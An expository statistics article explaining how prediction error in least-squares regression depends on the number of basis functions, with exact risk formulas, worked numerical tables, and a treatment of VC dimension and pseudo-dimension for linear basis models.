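# How prediction error depends on the number of basis functions in regression, and what VC dimension adds

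## Regression with a fixed set of basis functions

Regression predicts a number from an input: the strength of concrete from its recipe, say, or the pace of an Olympic marathon winner from the year of the race. An analyst has n past examples, each pairing an input x with an observed response y, and wants a function f that predicts well on examples still to come. A straight line is the simplest choice. Many relationships bend, though, and one way to follow a bend is to add up several fixed curves, each multiplied by a number that the data determine:

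f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)

The curves φ₁, …, φₘ are the basis functions, the multipliers w₁, …, wₘ are the weights, and m is the basis size. The analyst chooses the functions before seeing the data, so only the weights depend on the examples. A larger m lets the sum take more shapes, which tends to reduce prediction error, but it also leaves more weights to estimate from the same n noisy examples, which tends to increase it.

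### Polynomials, waves and learned functions

With the functions 1, x, x² and x³, the model is a cubic polynomial and m is 4. A polynomial of degree d has m = d + 1 weights. A Fourier series uses waves instead of powers of x. Lawrence's *Week 2: Basis Functions and Generalisation* gives an example with five functions: a constant, sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x.

Lawrence warns that powers of x grow very fast once x leaves the range from −1 to 1. Each power also extends over the whole axis, so changing its weight to improve the fit in one region alters the fit everywhere else. Christopher Bishop makes this second point in the textbook chapter *Linear Models for Regression* (2006), where he also describes bell-shaped basis functions that act mainly near their centres.

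All these models are linear in the weights, though usually not in x. For example, doubling every weight doubles the prediction. Because of this linearity, the best fit has an exact formula, and most of the exact results about prediction error depend on that formula.

Neural networks lack this property. The output of a simple network is also a weighted sum, but each function in the sum contains adjustable numbers, as in w₁φ(x; v₁) + w₂φ(x; v₂) + …, and training changes the v's along with the w's, so the curves themselves adapt to the data. The same curve can serve in both kinds of model. An s-shaped curve is a fixed basis function if its position and steepness are set before fitting. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh have students set such numbers by hand at first, with the aim of setting them automatically later. The number of functions describes a fixed basis much more fully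 than it describes a network. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that established theory can still explain how large networks predict, if it accounts for which solutions a model is biased toward as well as how many it could express.

### Least squares, training error and risk

Exact statements about error need an assumption about where the data come from. The usual one is that each response equals a target plus noise:

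yᵢ = f*(xᵢ) + εᵢ

The target f*(x) is the true average response at x. The noise εᵢ has mean zero and variance σ², and is independent of the input and of the noise in other examples. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, point out that independence from the input is a substantial assumption, because it excludes data that are noisier in some regions than in others. The target need not be a weighted sum of the chosen functions, and in practice it rarely is.

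Least squares picks the weights that minimise the training error, the mean squared error on the data used for fitting:

training error = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))²

To find them, arrange the values of the functions in a matrix Φ with n rows and m columns, so that row i and column j hold φⱼ(xᵢ). For the cubic, row i is (1, xᵢ, xᵢ², xᵢ³). The n fitted values are then Φw. At the minimum, a tiny change in any single weight leaves the training error level, which happens when the leftover errors y − Φŵ have a zero product with every column of Φ. That condition reads Φᵀ(y − Φŵ) = 0, and solving it gives

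ŵ = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀy

The inverse exists when no column is a weighted sum of the others, which requires m ≤ n. Geometrically, the n responses are one point in n-dimensional space, and the fitted values that the model can produce form an m-dimensional subspace. The least-squares fit is the point in that subspace closest to the responses.

A good fit to old data is only a means to an end. The risk of a fitted function f̂ is its expected squared error on a new example (x₀, y₀), noise included. The noise in the new response is independent of the fit, so the risk splits into two parts:

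risk = E[(y₀ − f̂(x₀))²] = σ² + E[(f*(x₀) − f̂(x₀))²]

No method can remove σ², since even the target has that much error. The second part, the excess risk, is the average squared distance between the fit and the target. Rosasco stresses in lecture slides that the excess risk is a random variable, since the fit changes with the training set. Formulas for it usually give its average over many possible training sets.

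### Why training error falls when risk may not

The basis functions have a fixed order, and the model of size m uses the first m of them. The models are nested, because setting the last weight to zero gives the next smaller model. Training error cannot rise as m grows, because least squares minimizes it over a set of fits that includes every fit the smaller model can produce.

With n = 40 data points and an ordered list of 100 basis functions, the training error is zero at m = 40 if the first 40 columns of Φ are linearly independent. This holds for any responses, including pure noise, because those columns span the whole space of response vectors. The remaining 60 functions cannot lower the training error further.

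This argument does not apply to risk. The standard demonstration, from Bishop's book *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, uses ten evenly spaced inputs between 0 and 1 and the target sin(2πx) with a little noise. A straight line misses the shape of the sine, and a cubic follows it well. The degree-9 polynomial has ten weights for ten points, so it passes through every point but swings widely between them. On 100 new responses, Bishop found low errors for degrees 3 to 8 and a very large error for degree 9. This is called overfitting. The fit follows the noise in the training responses as well as the target, and predictions get worse while the training error improves.

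A public notebook, *Example: Polynomial Curve Fitting*, reruns the case with a noise standard deviation of 0.25 and prints the fitted weights, which is enough to work out the errors exactly. For new inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, they come to:

| Model | Basis size m | Training error | Excess risk | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 0.231 | 0.203 | 0.266 |
| Cubic | 4 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.094 |
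| Degree 9 | 10 | 0 | 0.070 | 0.132 |

Replacing the line with the cubic lowers both the training error and the excess risk. Going from the cubic to degree 9 eliminates the remaining training error but more than doubles the excess risk. The degree-9 curve still predicts better than the straight line. About half of its excess risk comes from the gap between the first two points. Halfway across that gap, the target is 0.34, the cubic gives 0.45 and the degree-9 curve gives −0.39.

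Bishop calls the result seemingly paradoxical because the degree-9 family contains every cubic and the power series of a sine has terms of every order, so one might expect the fit to improve steadily with degree. Without noise, the degree-9 polynomial through the same ten inputs would stay within 0.001 of the sine. The family therefore contains an excellent approximation, and practically all of the 0.070 comes from noise that the fitting procedure has turned into wiggles. In *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, several of the degree-9 weights are around a million in size, with alternating signs. The resulting terms cancel to give the observed value at each of the ten inputs, but cancel much less neatly elsewhere.

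Whether a model is too complex therefore depends on the amount of data. Lawrence likewise argues that models are rarely more complex than the world that produced the data, and that the difficulty is estimating their weights from the data available. Bishop's degree-9 fit swings wildly with ten points but not with 100. The OpenTURNS software documentation page *Over-fitting and model selection* repeats the comparison with 11 and 100 points, and the degree-9 curve oscillates only with 11.

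Adding basis functions can far more than double the error on new data. In lecture slides, Abu-Mostafa fits polynomials of degree 2 and degree 10 to noisy data whose target is a polynomial of degree 10. Moving from degree 2 to degree 10 lowers the training error from 0.050 to 0.034 but raises the error on new data from 0.127 to 9.00, even though only the degree-10 polynomials include the target. In a second example, with no noise but a target of higher degree, the same change lowers the training error from 0.029 to 0.00001 and raises the error on new data from 0.120 to 7,680. Detail in the target that the basis functions cannot express affects the weights much as noise does.

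The University of Edinburgh's *Linear regression, overfitting, and regularization* describes the opposite extreme, a target with no detail, where the responses are pure noise of variance 1, unrelated to the input. The best prediction is zero everywhere, which has a risk of 1. A model with many basis functions reaches a training error below 1, but its risk is above 1.

### The same inputs or new ones

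"New data" can mean two things, and the formulas for risk differ between them. With fixed inputs, the analyst imagines measuring again at exactly the same x₁, …, xₙ and asks how well the fit predicts the fresh responses ỹᵢ:

fixed-input error = E[(1/n) Σᵢ (ỹᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))²]

With random inputs, the new example has its own input x₀, drawn from the same distribution as the training inputs, as in the definition of risk above. Fixed inputs suit an experiment on a set grid of temperatures, where the aim is to remove noise from the readings. Most prediction problems involve new inputs, but Rosset and Tibshirani describe the fixed view as arguably the predominant one in regression, from introductory teaching to current research.

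A curve that passes through every training point can have a far larger error at new inputs than at the old ones. At an old input it predicts the old response, so its error on a new response there is the difference between two independent draws of noise, which has an expected square of 2σ². Lukoševičius (2017) reran the sine example with ten random inputs and a noise standard deviation of 0.2, which makes 2σ² equal to 0.08, or 0.28 as a root-mean-square error. On ten new inputs, the root-mean-square error of the degree-9 fit was about 1,351. Two of the randomly drawn training inputs happened to be very close together, at 0.15599 and 0.15602. Their responses carry different noise, so a curve through both has to be almost vertical there, and a polynomial that steep at one point has very large errors at others.

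Rosset and Tibshirani prove that, for least squares, the expected error at new inputs is never lower than at old inputs when both come from the same distribution, whatever the target. The proof requires m ≤ n and independent columns. The result does not extend to every fitting method, and they show that a heavy penalty on large weights can make predictions less variable at new inputs than at old ones.

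How error changes with flexibility also depends on whether it is measured at the training inputs or at new ones. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, traces several textbook intuitions to the assumption of fixed inputs and tests them on k-nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the responses of the k nearest training points. A smaller k gives a more flexible fit. At a training input, k = 1 returns that point's own response, which is right on average. At a new input, the nearest training point is some distance away, so its response can be off even without noise. In Curth's noise-free simulations with 100 training points, k = 1 was best at the training inputs, but a moderate k was best at new ones. So when the inputs are new, error that falls and then rises with flexibility does not prove that the data are noisy.

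These cases raise two questions. The first is how risk changes as m grows. Going from a moderate basis to a large one raised the excess risk about twofold in one sine example and more than a millionfold in another (a root-mean-square error of 1,351 is a squared error of about 1.8 million), although both had the same target, the same ten weights and noise of similar size. The second is whether a measure that does not depend on the target, the noise or the position of the inputs can predict such changes. Basis size is one such measure. VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of yes/no functions can label in every possible way, is another. *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* mentions a rule of thumb of at least five or ten data points per weight, but adds that the number of weights may be the wrong thing to count.

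## How risk changes as basis functions are added

Excess risk has two parts, the error from what the chosen basis functions cannot represent and the error from estimating their weights. Under suitable assumptions, each part has an exact formula, so one can calculate the best number of basis functions.

### Approximation error and estimation error

Let f_m be the weighted sum of the first m functions that comes closest to the target on average over new inputs. Least squares would arrive at f_m if it had unlimited data. The approximation error is the average squared distance between the target and f_m, and the estimation error is the average squared distance between f_m and the actual fit f̂. The two add up to the excess risk:

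excess risk = E[(f*(x₀) − f_m(x₀))²] + E[(f_m(x₀) − f̂(x₀))²]

Expanding the square also produces a cross term, the average product of f* − f_m and f_m − f̂. This term is zero because f_m is the best available sum. If f* − f_m had a nonzero average product with some weighted sum of the m functions, adding or subtracting a little of that sum would bring f_m closer to the target.

In Bishop's sine example, the excess risk shifts from approximation error to estimation error as the polynomial's degree rises. The fitted straight line has an excess risk of 0.203, of which 0.196 is the approximation error of the best possible line and only 0.007 comes from estimating the two weights. The fitted cubic has an excess risk of 0.032, of which 0.004 is approximation error and 0.028 is estimation error. At degree 9, nearly all of the 0.070 excess risk is estimation error.

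Approximation error cannot rise as m grows, since the models are nested. How fast it falls depends on the target and on the order in which the functions are added. Many textbooks split the excess risk into squared bias and variance instead of approximation and estimation error. The bias is the difference between the target and the average fit over many training sets. For least squares, the two splits are the same at fixed inputs but differ slightly at new inputs, because part of the estimation error there comes from the target and counts as bias.

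### The cost of a function at fixed inputs

The simplest exact result concerns fresh responses at the same n inputs, with a target that lies inside the model. The target is then some weighted sum of the m functions, and the approximation error is zero. Stack the target's values at the n inputs into a vector f*, and the noise into a vector ε, so that y = f* + ε. The fitted values are

ŷ = Hy, with H = Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ

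The matrix H projects the response vector onto the model's m-dimensional subspace. The vector f* already lies in that subspace, so H leaves it unchanged, and the error of the fit is

ŷ − f* = Hε

In other words, the fit errs by exactly that part of the noise which the model can reproduce. The noise vector has an average squared size of σ² in each of n perpendicular directions, and the subspace contains m of them. In symbols, the average squared length of Hε is σ² times the trace of H (the sum of its diagonal entries). The trace stays the same when the factors of a product rotate, so the trace of H equals the trace of (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀΦ, an m-by-m identity matrix, which is m. Dividing by n gives

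estimation error = σ²m/n

The remaining n − m directions of noise are left in the residuals y − ŷ, which gives the expected training error:

expected training error = σ²(1 − m/n)

A fresh response at an old input has its own noise, so the expected squared error there is σ² + σ²m/n. Subtracting the training error leaves a gap of

2σ²m/n

The factor of 2 arises because the fit absorbs a share m/n of the noise, which lowers the training error and raises the error on fresh responses by the same amount. With n = 40 and σ² = 0.04, each function adds 0.001 to the estimation error and 0.002 to the gap. A model with ten functions has an expected training error of 0.03 and an expected error of 0.05 on fresh responses.

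The derivation assumes that the noise has equal variance and is uncorrelated across examples, but the noise need not be normal. It also assumes the rank condition, that no column of Φ is a weighted sum of the others. When this condition fails, the estimation error depends on the rank of Φ, which is the dimension of the subspace, rather than on m. For example, adding sin²x to a basis that already contains 1 and cos²x enlarges neither the subspace nor the estimation error. The rank can also be less than m because inputs repeat. Forty readings taken at ten distinct temperatures allow a rank of at most 10, however many functions of temperature the basis contains.

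When the target f* lies outside the model, the projection misses part of it. If the missed part has average squared size B over the n inputs, the training error is B + σ²(1 − m/n) and the error on fresh responses is B + σ²(1 + m/n). Rosset and Tibshirani note that the gap is therefore still exactly 2σ²m/n. They also give a more general form of the gap, twice the average covariance between a training response and its fitted value, which applies to methods other than least squares.

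A blog post on polynomial regression, *Complexity Penalties in Statistical Learning*, presents the gap as a penalty to add to the training error. One reader doubted the formula because the penalty seemed very low for a polynomial that passes through all n points, and the author replied by adding the rank condition. The low value is correct for fresh responses at the original inputs, so the reader's doubt is justified only for new inputs.

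### The Breiman–Freedman formula for new inputs

The error at new inputs depends on where the training inputs fall, and calculating its exact average requires an assumption about their distribution. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) notes that earlier work had uniform bounds on the expected risk only for Gaussian inputs, because statisticians knew the needed averages in closed form only in that case. Breiman and Freedman (1983) did the classical calculation in *How Many Variables Should Be Entered in a Regression Equation?*. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2020) restate it in a convenient form in *Two models of double descent for weak features*.

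Their setting has D functions in total. The target is a weighted sum of all of them, with weights w₁, …, w_D, and the model uses m. At a random input, the values φ₁(x), …, φ_D(x) are independent standard normal numbers. Powers of a single x cannot behave like this, since x determines x². The natural example is an input with D separately measured components, where φⱼ(x) is simply the jth component. Write r_m for the sum of the squared weights of the functions that the model omits. Belkin and colleagues give the risk, for m up to n − 2, as

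risk = (σ² + r_m) × (1 + m/(n − m − 1))

The expected risk is infinite when m is n − 1, n or n + 1. A different formula applies for larger m and is covered in the discussion of models with more functions than data points.

The first factor arises because the omitted functions act as extra noise. Each response is the sum of the included terms, the omitted terms, and noise. The omitted terms have mean zero and variance r_m, and they are independent of every function in the model. Fitting the first m functions is therefore equivalent to fitting a model that contains the target, but with noise variance σ² + r_m instead of σ². This is an exact version of the effect in Abu-Mostafa's noiseless polynomial example. The omitted terms add r_m to the risk as approximation error and r_m × m/(n − m − 1) as estimation error.

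Independence makes this exact, but a weaker version holds without it. Sines and cosines over a full period, for instance, are not independent, but their average products are zero. *Nonparametric Regression on Fixed-Cardinality Subsets* (2026), which studies regression on inputs that are sets of a given size, finds that the error in the weights again comes from the noise and the omitted component. The average product of the omitted component with each included function is zero over the whole distribution but almost never exactly zero in a finite sample, and least squares turns this accidental correlation into errors in the weights.

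The second factor comes from the precision of the individual weights. Each function has a column in Φ, and subtracting that column's best approximation by the other m − 1 columns leaves the only part that can distinguish the function's contribution from theirs. If this remainder has squared length ℓ, the variance of the estimated weight, given the inputs, is (σ² + r_m)/ℓ. The column starts as a vector of n independent standard normal numbers, and subtracting the approximation removes m − 1 directions, so ℓ is a sum of n − m + 1 squared standard normal numbers. The reciprocal of a sum of k such squares has average 1/(k − 2) when k is greater than 2. Here k = n − m + 1, so each weight has an average squared error of (σ² + r_m)/(n − m − 1). The functions are uncorrelated and have unit variance, so the squared errors of the m weights add up to the estimation error.

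*Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives a three-line proof for the case where no functions are omitted, using the known average of the inverse of ΦᵀΦ. The proof also covers correlated functions. Correlation makes no difference when the target lies inside the model, because replacing the functions with uncorrelated linear combinations of them doesn't change the fitted function.

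When the target lies inside the model, the estimation error is σ²m/n at the old inputs and σ²m/(n − m − 1) at new ones. The two are nearly equal when m is much smaller than n. With n = 40, the error at new inputs is about twice the error at old inputs when m = 20 (1.05σ² against 0.5σ²), and 40 times as large when m = 38.

The divergence near m = n has a geometric cause. At m = n − 1, the part of each column that the other columns don't explain lies in a space of only two dimensions, and there is an appreciable chance that it is almost zero. The data then hardly determine that column's weight, and a little noise can make it enormous. For any particular weight, half of all training sets would still give a variance below 0.72(σ² + r_m), but the rest include cases so extreme that the average is infinite. The expected risk is therefore infinite even though every single fit has a finite error.

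The average error describes individual fits better away from the threshold. Belkin and colleagues prove that, for large samples and m well below n, the error of a single fit is with high probability close to the value given by nearly the same formula, although the guarantee gives no useful bound at n = 40. The estimator in *Nonparametric Regression on Fixed-Cardinality Subsets* avoids the bad cases by predicting zero instead of using least squares when the matrix ΦᵀΦ is too close to singular. This adds a term to the error bound to account for the training sets on which this happens.

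### An example with 40 data points and 100 functions

Belkin and colleagues plot the formula for n = 40, D = 100 and σ² = 0.04. The squared weights are proportional to 1/j² and sum to 1, and the functions enter in order of decreasing weight. The first function alone accounts for 61% of the target's variance, the second for 15% and the tenth for 0.6%. The formula gives the following values:

| Basis size m | Expected training error | Approximation error | Estimation error | Risk |
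|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.040 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.040 |
| 2 | 0.262 | 0.235 | 0.015 | 0.290 |
| 5 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.021 | 0.166 |
| 8 | 0.085 | 0.066 | 0.027 | 0.133 |
| 14 | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.119 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.067 | 0.131 |
| 30 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.180 | 0.234 |
| 38 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 1.892 | 1.942 |

The risk in the last column is the sum of the noise variance, the approximation error and the estimation error. It is lowest at m = 14, but any m from 11 to 17 gives a risk within 3% of the minimum. Using 8 functions instead of 14 raises the risk by only 12%, but using 38 multiplies it by 16. The expected training error declines steadily toward zero as m increases, so it does not show where the risk is lowest.

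A short calculation shows why the minimum falls where it does. Since 1 + m/(n − m − 1) equals (n − 1)/(n − m − 1), adding the next function lowers the risk exactly when

w²ₘ₊₁ > (σ² + r_m)/(n − m − 1)

The left side is how much the new function would reduce the approximation error. The right side is the average squared error of the weights the model already estimates. The fourteenth function narrowly meets the condition, with 0.00312 on the left and 0.00305 on the right. The fifteenth fails it, with 0.00272 against 0.00304. It does contribute to the target, and including it would reduce the prediction error if its weight were known. But estimating that weight from 40 noisy data points adds more error than the function removes.

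The best number of functions is different when error is measured at the training inputs. There the omitted functions add only r_m(1 − m/n) to the average error, because the fit partly adapts to their values at those points, and the estimation error is σ²m/n. In this example, the error on fresh responses at the training inputs is lowest at m = 23, where it is 0.071. Even at m = 40, where the curve passes through every training point, it is only 0.080, which is below the lowest risk at new inputs. At new inputs, using 23 functions gives a risk of 0.146, 23% above the minimum. Breiman and Spector (1992) studied which of a sequence of models is best when the inputs are random, in *Submodel Selection and Evaluation in Regression. The X-Random Case*. They called analytical results difficult, if not impossible, and relied on extensive simulation.

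Breiman and Freedman conclude that the best number of variables is a small fraction of the number of data points. In the example, that fraction is 35% because the noise is weak compared with the target.

### Why the order of the functions matters

The U-shape in the table depends on the functions entering in order of importance, which requires knowledge that an analyst seldom has. Belkin and colleagues call this choice "prescient" and compare it with picking m of the 100 functions at random. A random selection of m functions omits, on average, a share 1 − m/100 of the total squared weight. The average approximation error then falls in a straight line, by 0.01 per function, instead of dropping steeply at first. The table also includes the worst order, with the least important functions first:

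| Basis size m | Risk, largest weights first | Average risk, random order | Risk, smallest weights first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| 14 | 0.119 | 1.40 | 1.62 |
| 20 | 0.131 | 1.72 | 2.13 |
| 30 | 0.234 | 3.21 | 4.50 |
| 38 | 1.94 | 25.7 | 40.4 |

When functions are added in random order, the average risk rises from the first function onward, and the best model below the threshold is the empty one, which always predicts zero. At m = 14 the risk can be 0.119 or 1.62 with the same sample size, target and noise, so the number of functions alone does not determine the risk.

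Random order can never produce a U-shaped average curve below the threshold in this setting. If the D functions have a total squared weight W, the average risk is

(σ² + W(1 − m/D)) × (n − 1)/(n − m − 1)

This expression rises at every step when σ² + W is greater than W(n − 1)/D, and falls at every step when it is smaller. The direction never changes because neither quantity depends on m. In the example, 1.04 exceeds 0.39, so the risk rises throughout. It would rise even without noise, because there are more functions than data points and each function captures too little of the target to offset the error added by estimating its weight. With only 30 functions in total, 1.04 would be less than 1.3, and the risk would fall until the model contained all of them.

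These are averages over all orders of adding the functions, and a single order can look different. The risk would drop sharply when the function that accounts for 61% of the target's variance is added, unless m is already very close to n.

In an experiment by Curth, risk falls and then rises as functions are added. There are 100 training points, the noise variance is 0.25, and the target gives equal weight to 50 functions, with a total squared weight of 1. These 50 useful functions are added first, followed by functions unrelated to the target. If the inputs are standard normal, the formula gives a risk that falls from 1.25 with no functions to 0.51 with 50, then rises to 2.75 with 90. The risk is U-shaped because the useful functions come before the useless ones. The order within the useful group makes no difference here. If the 50 useful functions were shuffled among 50 useless ones, the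 average risk would rise from the start, since 1.25 exceeds 99/100.

*Multiple Descent* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) isolates variance, the other half of the trade-off. In its setting, the target contains only the functions added so far, so the approximation error is zero at every basis size below n. The paper proves that adding a function then never lowers the risk, whatever the distribution of the inputs. An extra column never lowers the variance of least-squares predictions at any given input, and there is no approximation error left to reduce. For suitable non-Gaussian inputs, a single added function can raise the risk by any chosen amount. Chen and colleagues conclude that the U-shape arises from a particular interaction between the data and the fitting method, and is not an intrinsic property of a family of models.

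A basis usually has a natural order, such as low powers before high ones or slow waves before fast ones. Using the first m functions in that order assumes that the target is smooth. If it is, the early functions carry most of the squared weight and the risk curve resembles the first column of the table. If the target is a single fast oscillation, the slow waves contribute nothing, so the risk rises until the matching wave is added. Belkin and colleagues draw a similar contrast between scientific applications, where researchers select variables for known reasons, and tasks such as image recognition, where useful features are plentiful but individually weak.

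### How the best basis size grows with the data

When the order is favourable, the approximation error often falls roughly as a power of m. Suppose it equals Cm^(−a) for some positive constants C and a, and that m is small enough compared with n for the estimation error to be close to σ²m/n. Then

excess risk ≈ Cm^(−a) + σ²m/n

At the minimum, one more function reduces the first term by as much as it increases the second, which means that aCm^(−a−1) = σ²/n. Solving for m gives

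best m ≈ (aCn/σ²)^(1/(a+1))

At the best *m*, the estimation error is *a* times the approximation error, so the two are equal only when *a* = 1. The remaining excess risk is proportional to (σ²/n)^(a/(a+1)). Both the best *m* and this excess risk depend on the sample size and noise variance only through the ratio n/σ², so halving the noise variance has the same effect on the best *m* as doubling the sample size.

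The exponent a measures how easily the functions approximate the target. For Fourier series and targets with s well-behaved derivatives, the standard value is a = 2s. *Finite sample expansions and risk bounds in high-dimensional SLS models* (2024) carries out this minimisation and finds a best m of order n^(1/(2s+1)) and a risk of order n^(−2s/(2s+1)). With a thousand times more data, the best m grows tenfold for a target with one derivative but only about fourfold for a target with two, and the excess risk shrinks faster in the second case. *Nonparametric principal subspace regression* (2019) obtains the same exponents for smooth periodic targets and notes that the rate is minimax, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster one for every target in the class.

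More inputs make approximation harder. With d input variables and the same smoothness s, the approximation error is of order m^(−2s/d). *Distributional Regression for Arbitrary Response Variables Using ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) balances this against m/n and finds that the best m is of order n^(d/(2s+d)), which gives an error of order n^(−2s/(2s+d)). When s = 2, halving the excess risk takes about 2.4 times as much data with one input and about 11 times as much with ten. The best m also grows much faster with ten inputs, as n^0.71 instead of n^0.2, because a smooth function of ten variables has many more independent patterns to estimate.

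In the example with 100 functions, the squared weights fall as 1/j² and their remaining sum falls roughly as 1/m, so a is about 1 and C is about 0.61. The approximate formula then gives a best m of 25 at n = 40, well above the true value of 14. The approximation fails because m is not small compared with n, and so the estimation error grows much faster than σ²m/n. The exact formula gives these results for other sample sizes:

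| Sample size n | Best basis size m | m/n | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.183 |
| 40 | 14 | 0.35 | 0.119 |
| 80 | 23 | 0.29 | 0.085 |
| 160 | 38 | 0.24 | 0.065 |

The best number of basis functions keeps growing with the sample size, but from n = 40 onward it grows more slowly than the sample, so the number of data points per weight rises from about three to more than four. A fixed rule such as ten points per weight would give 4 functions at n = 40, with a risk of 0.189 instead of 0.119. The best number depends on the noise and the target's weights. The analyst knows neither, so practical selection criteria have to estimate it from the data.

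The best basis size falls as noise increases. At n = 40, it is 18 when σ² is 0.01, 14 when σ² is 0.04, 9 when σ² is 0.16 and 4 when σ² is 1. With no noise at all, it is still only 22. Adding more functions than that makes predictions at new inputs worse, because the functions the model still omits distort its weights.

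## What VC dimension measures, and why it counts basis functions here

VC dimension is a property of a class of functions, here all the functions a model can produce by varying its weights. Unlike the best basis size, it does not depend on the noise or the target, so an analyst can work it out before collecting any data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced it in 1968 for functions with yes-or-no outputs, and applying it to regression takes one extra step. For a fixed basis, it equals the number of linearly independent basis functions.

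### Shattering

There are 2^k ways to label k points yes or no. A class of yes/no functions shatters the points if each labelling is produced by some function in the class. The VC dimension h is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the example of intervals on a line, where each function's value is yes inside its interval and no outside. With two points, intervals can cover both, either one, or neither, so they can produce all four labellings. With three points, no interval can cover the outer two and miss the middle one, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2.

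Straight lines in the plane, with yes on one side and no on the other, have VC dimension 3. If three points form a triangle, a line can separate any corner from the other two or leave all three on the same side, and swapping the sides gives the remaining labellings. With four points, some labelling is always impossible. If the points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other, and if one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. In d dimensions, hyperplanes have VC dimension d + 1.

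*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) emphasises that the definition requires the class to shatter only one set of h points. Straight lines cannot shatter three points in a row, because no line separates the middle point from the outer two, but their VC dimension is still 3 because they can shatter the corners of a triangle. Finding one set of m points that the class can shatter therefore proves that h is at least m, while proving that h is less than m requires showing that the class cannot shatter any set of m points.

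Beyond h points, a class can produce only some of the possible labellings. Sauer's lemma limits their number on n points to the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, i) for i from 0 to h, and upper limits on risk use this count. For 40 points and h = 14, the limit is about 44 billion, or 4% of the 1.1 trillion possible labellings. For h = 5, it is 760,099, less than one in a million.

### Why a fixed basis of m functions has VC dimension m

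A regression model f becomes a yes/no function if we assign "yes" to every x where f(x) is above zero and "no" to the rest. Johnson (2013), in *Some new maximum VC classes*, credits Richard Dudley with the theorem that the class of these yes/no functions has VC dimension exactly m if the m basis functions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

In the first half of the proof, we choose m points, one at a time, so that the class shatters them. We start with a point where φ₁ is not zero. Suppose the values of the first k functions at the first k points form an invertible k-by-k matrix. We add a column for φₖ₊₁ and a row for a new point x. The determinant of the larger matrix is a weighted sum of φ₁(x), …, φₖ₊₁(x), in which the weight on φₖ₊₁(x) is the determinant of the old matrix, which is not zero. Because the functions are linearly independent, this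 sum cannot be zero at every x, so some x makes the larger matrix invertible. After m points, the matrix Φ is square and invertible. For any labelling, let v contain 1 for each yes and −1 for each no. The weights w = Φ⁻¹v then produce that labelling.

Johnson proves that if the functions are analytic, as polynomials, sines and cosines are, almost every choice of m points gives an invertible matrix, so points drawn at random from a uniform or normal distribution give one with probability 1.

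The second half shows that no m + 1 points work. The values of a weighted sum at m + 1 points form a vector of length m + 1, but varying the m weights covers at most m dimensions. Some direction is therefore perpendicular to all these vectors, which means that there are numbers a₁, …, aₘ₊₁, not all zero, with

a₁f(x₁) + … + aₘ₊₁f(xₘ₊₁) = 0

for every f in the class. At least one aᵢ is positive, if necessary after reversing all the signs. Now try to answer yes where aᵢ is positive and no everywhere else. Every term with a positive aᵢ would be above zero, and no other term would be below zero. The sum would then be positive, which contradicts the equation, so the class cannot produce this labelling.

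For cubics, m is 4, and the equation for five evenly spaced points is

f(0) − 4f(1) + 6f(2) − 4f(3) + f(4) = 0

No cubic can produce the labelling yes, no, yes, no, yes, because that requires crossing zero four times and a cubic can cross at most three times.

### Pseudo-dimension

A single cut at zero can describe a class of real-valued functions poorly. For example, if the model predicts the exponential of a weighted sum, every prediction is positive, so every answer is yes and the VC dimension is 0, however flexible the curves are. Pseudo-dimension avoids this by allowing a separate threshold for each point. *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension* (2024) says that a class pseudo-shatters k points if there are thresholds t₁, …, tₖ such that, for every yes/no labelling of the points, some function in the class is above the threshold at each point labelled yes and at or below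 it at each point labelled no. The pseudo-dimension is the size of the largest set the class pseudo-shatters. According to *Learning Internal Representations (PhD Thesis)* (2019), David Pollard essentially defined it in 1984, and David Haussler named it in 1992.

For weighted sums of m linearly independent functions, the pseudo-dimension is also m, and the proof is nearly the same. In the first half, v holds tᵢ + 1 for each yes and tᵢ − 1 for each no. In the second half, the sum of the terms aᵢ(f(xᵢ) − tᵢ) is the same number for every f, though not necessarily zero. If that number is zero or negative, the labelling described above is still impossible. If it is positive, the impossible labelling is yes where aᵢ is negative and no elsewhere. *An Introduction to Permutation Processes (version 0.5)* (2024) proves a slightly weaker upper bound, m + 1, because its argument treats the thresholds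 as one more dimension. The exponential model also has pseudo-dimension m, since e^(f(x)) is above a positive threshold t exactly when f(x) is above log t.

The invertible matrix in the proof also lets least squares fit data exactly. With 14 basis functions, the model can fit any responses at 14 suitable points, but it can't fit arbitrary responses at 15. So for a fixed basis, VC dimension is also the largest number of arbitrary responses the model can fit exactly.

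Linear independence depends on which inputs can occur. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020) studies these classes on restricted sets of inputs, where the relevant dimension is that of the functions on those inputs. If only ten temperatures are possible, for example, the VC dimension is at most 10.

### When the number of parameters is the wrong count

These results might suggest that VC dimension is simply the number of adjustable numbers in a model. But *Modeling the Uncertainty in Complex Engineering Systems* describes it as a purely combinatorial concept, with no connection in advance to the geometric notion of dimension. Examples show that it can be larger than the number of adjustable numbers, equal to it or smaller:

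| The function answers yes | Adjustable numbers | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| on one side of a line in the plane | 3 | 3 |
| inside a disc in the plane | 3 | 3 |
| where a quadratic in two inputs is positive | 6 | 6 |
| where w₁ + w₂cos²x + w₃sin²x is positive | 3 | 2 |
| where sin(ax) is positive | 1 | infinite |
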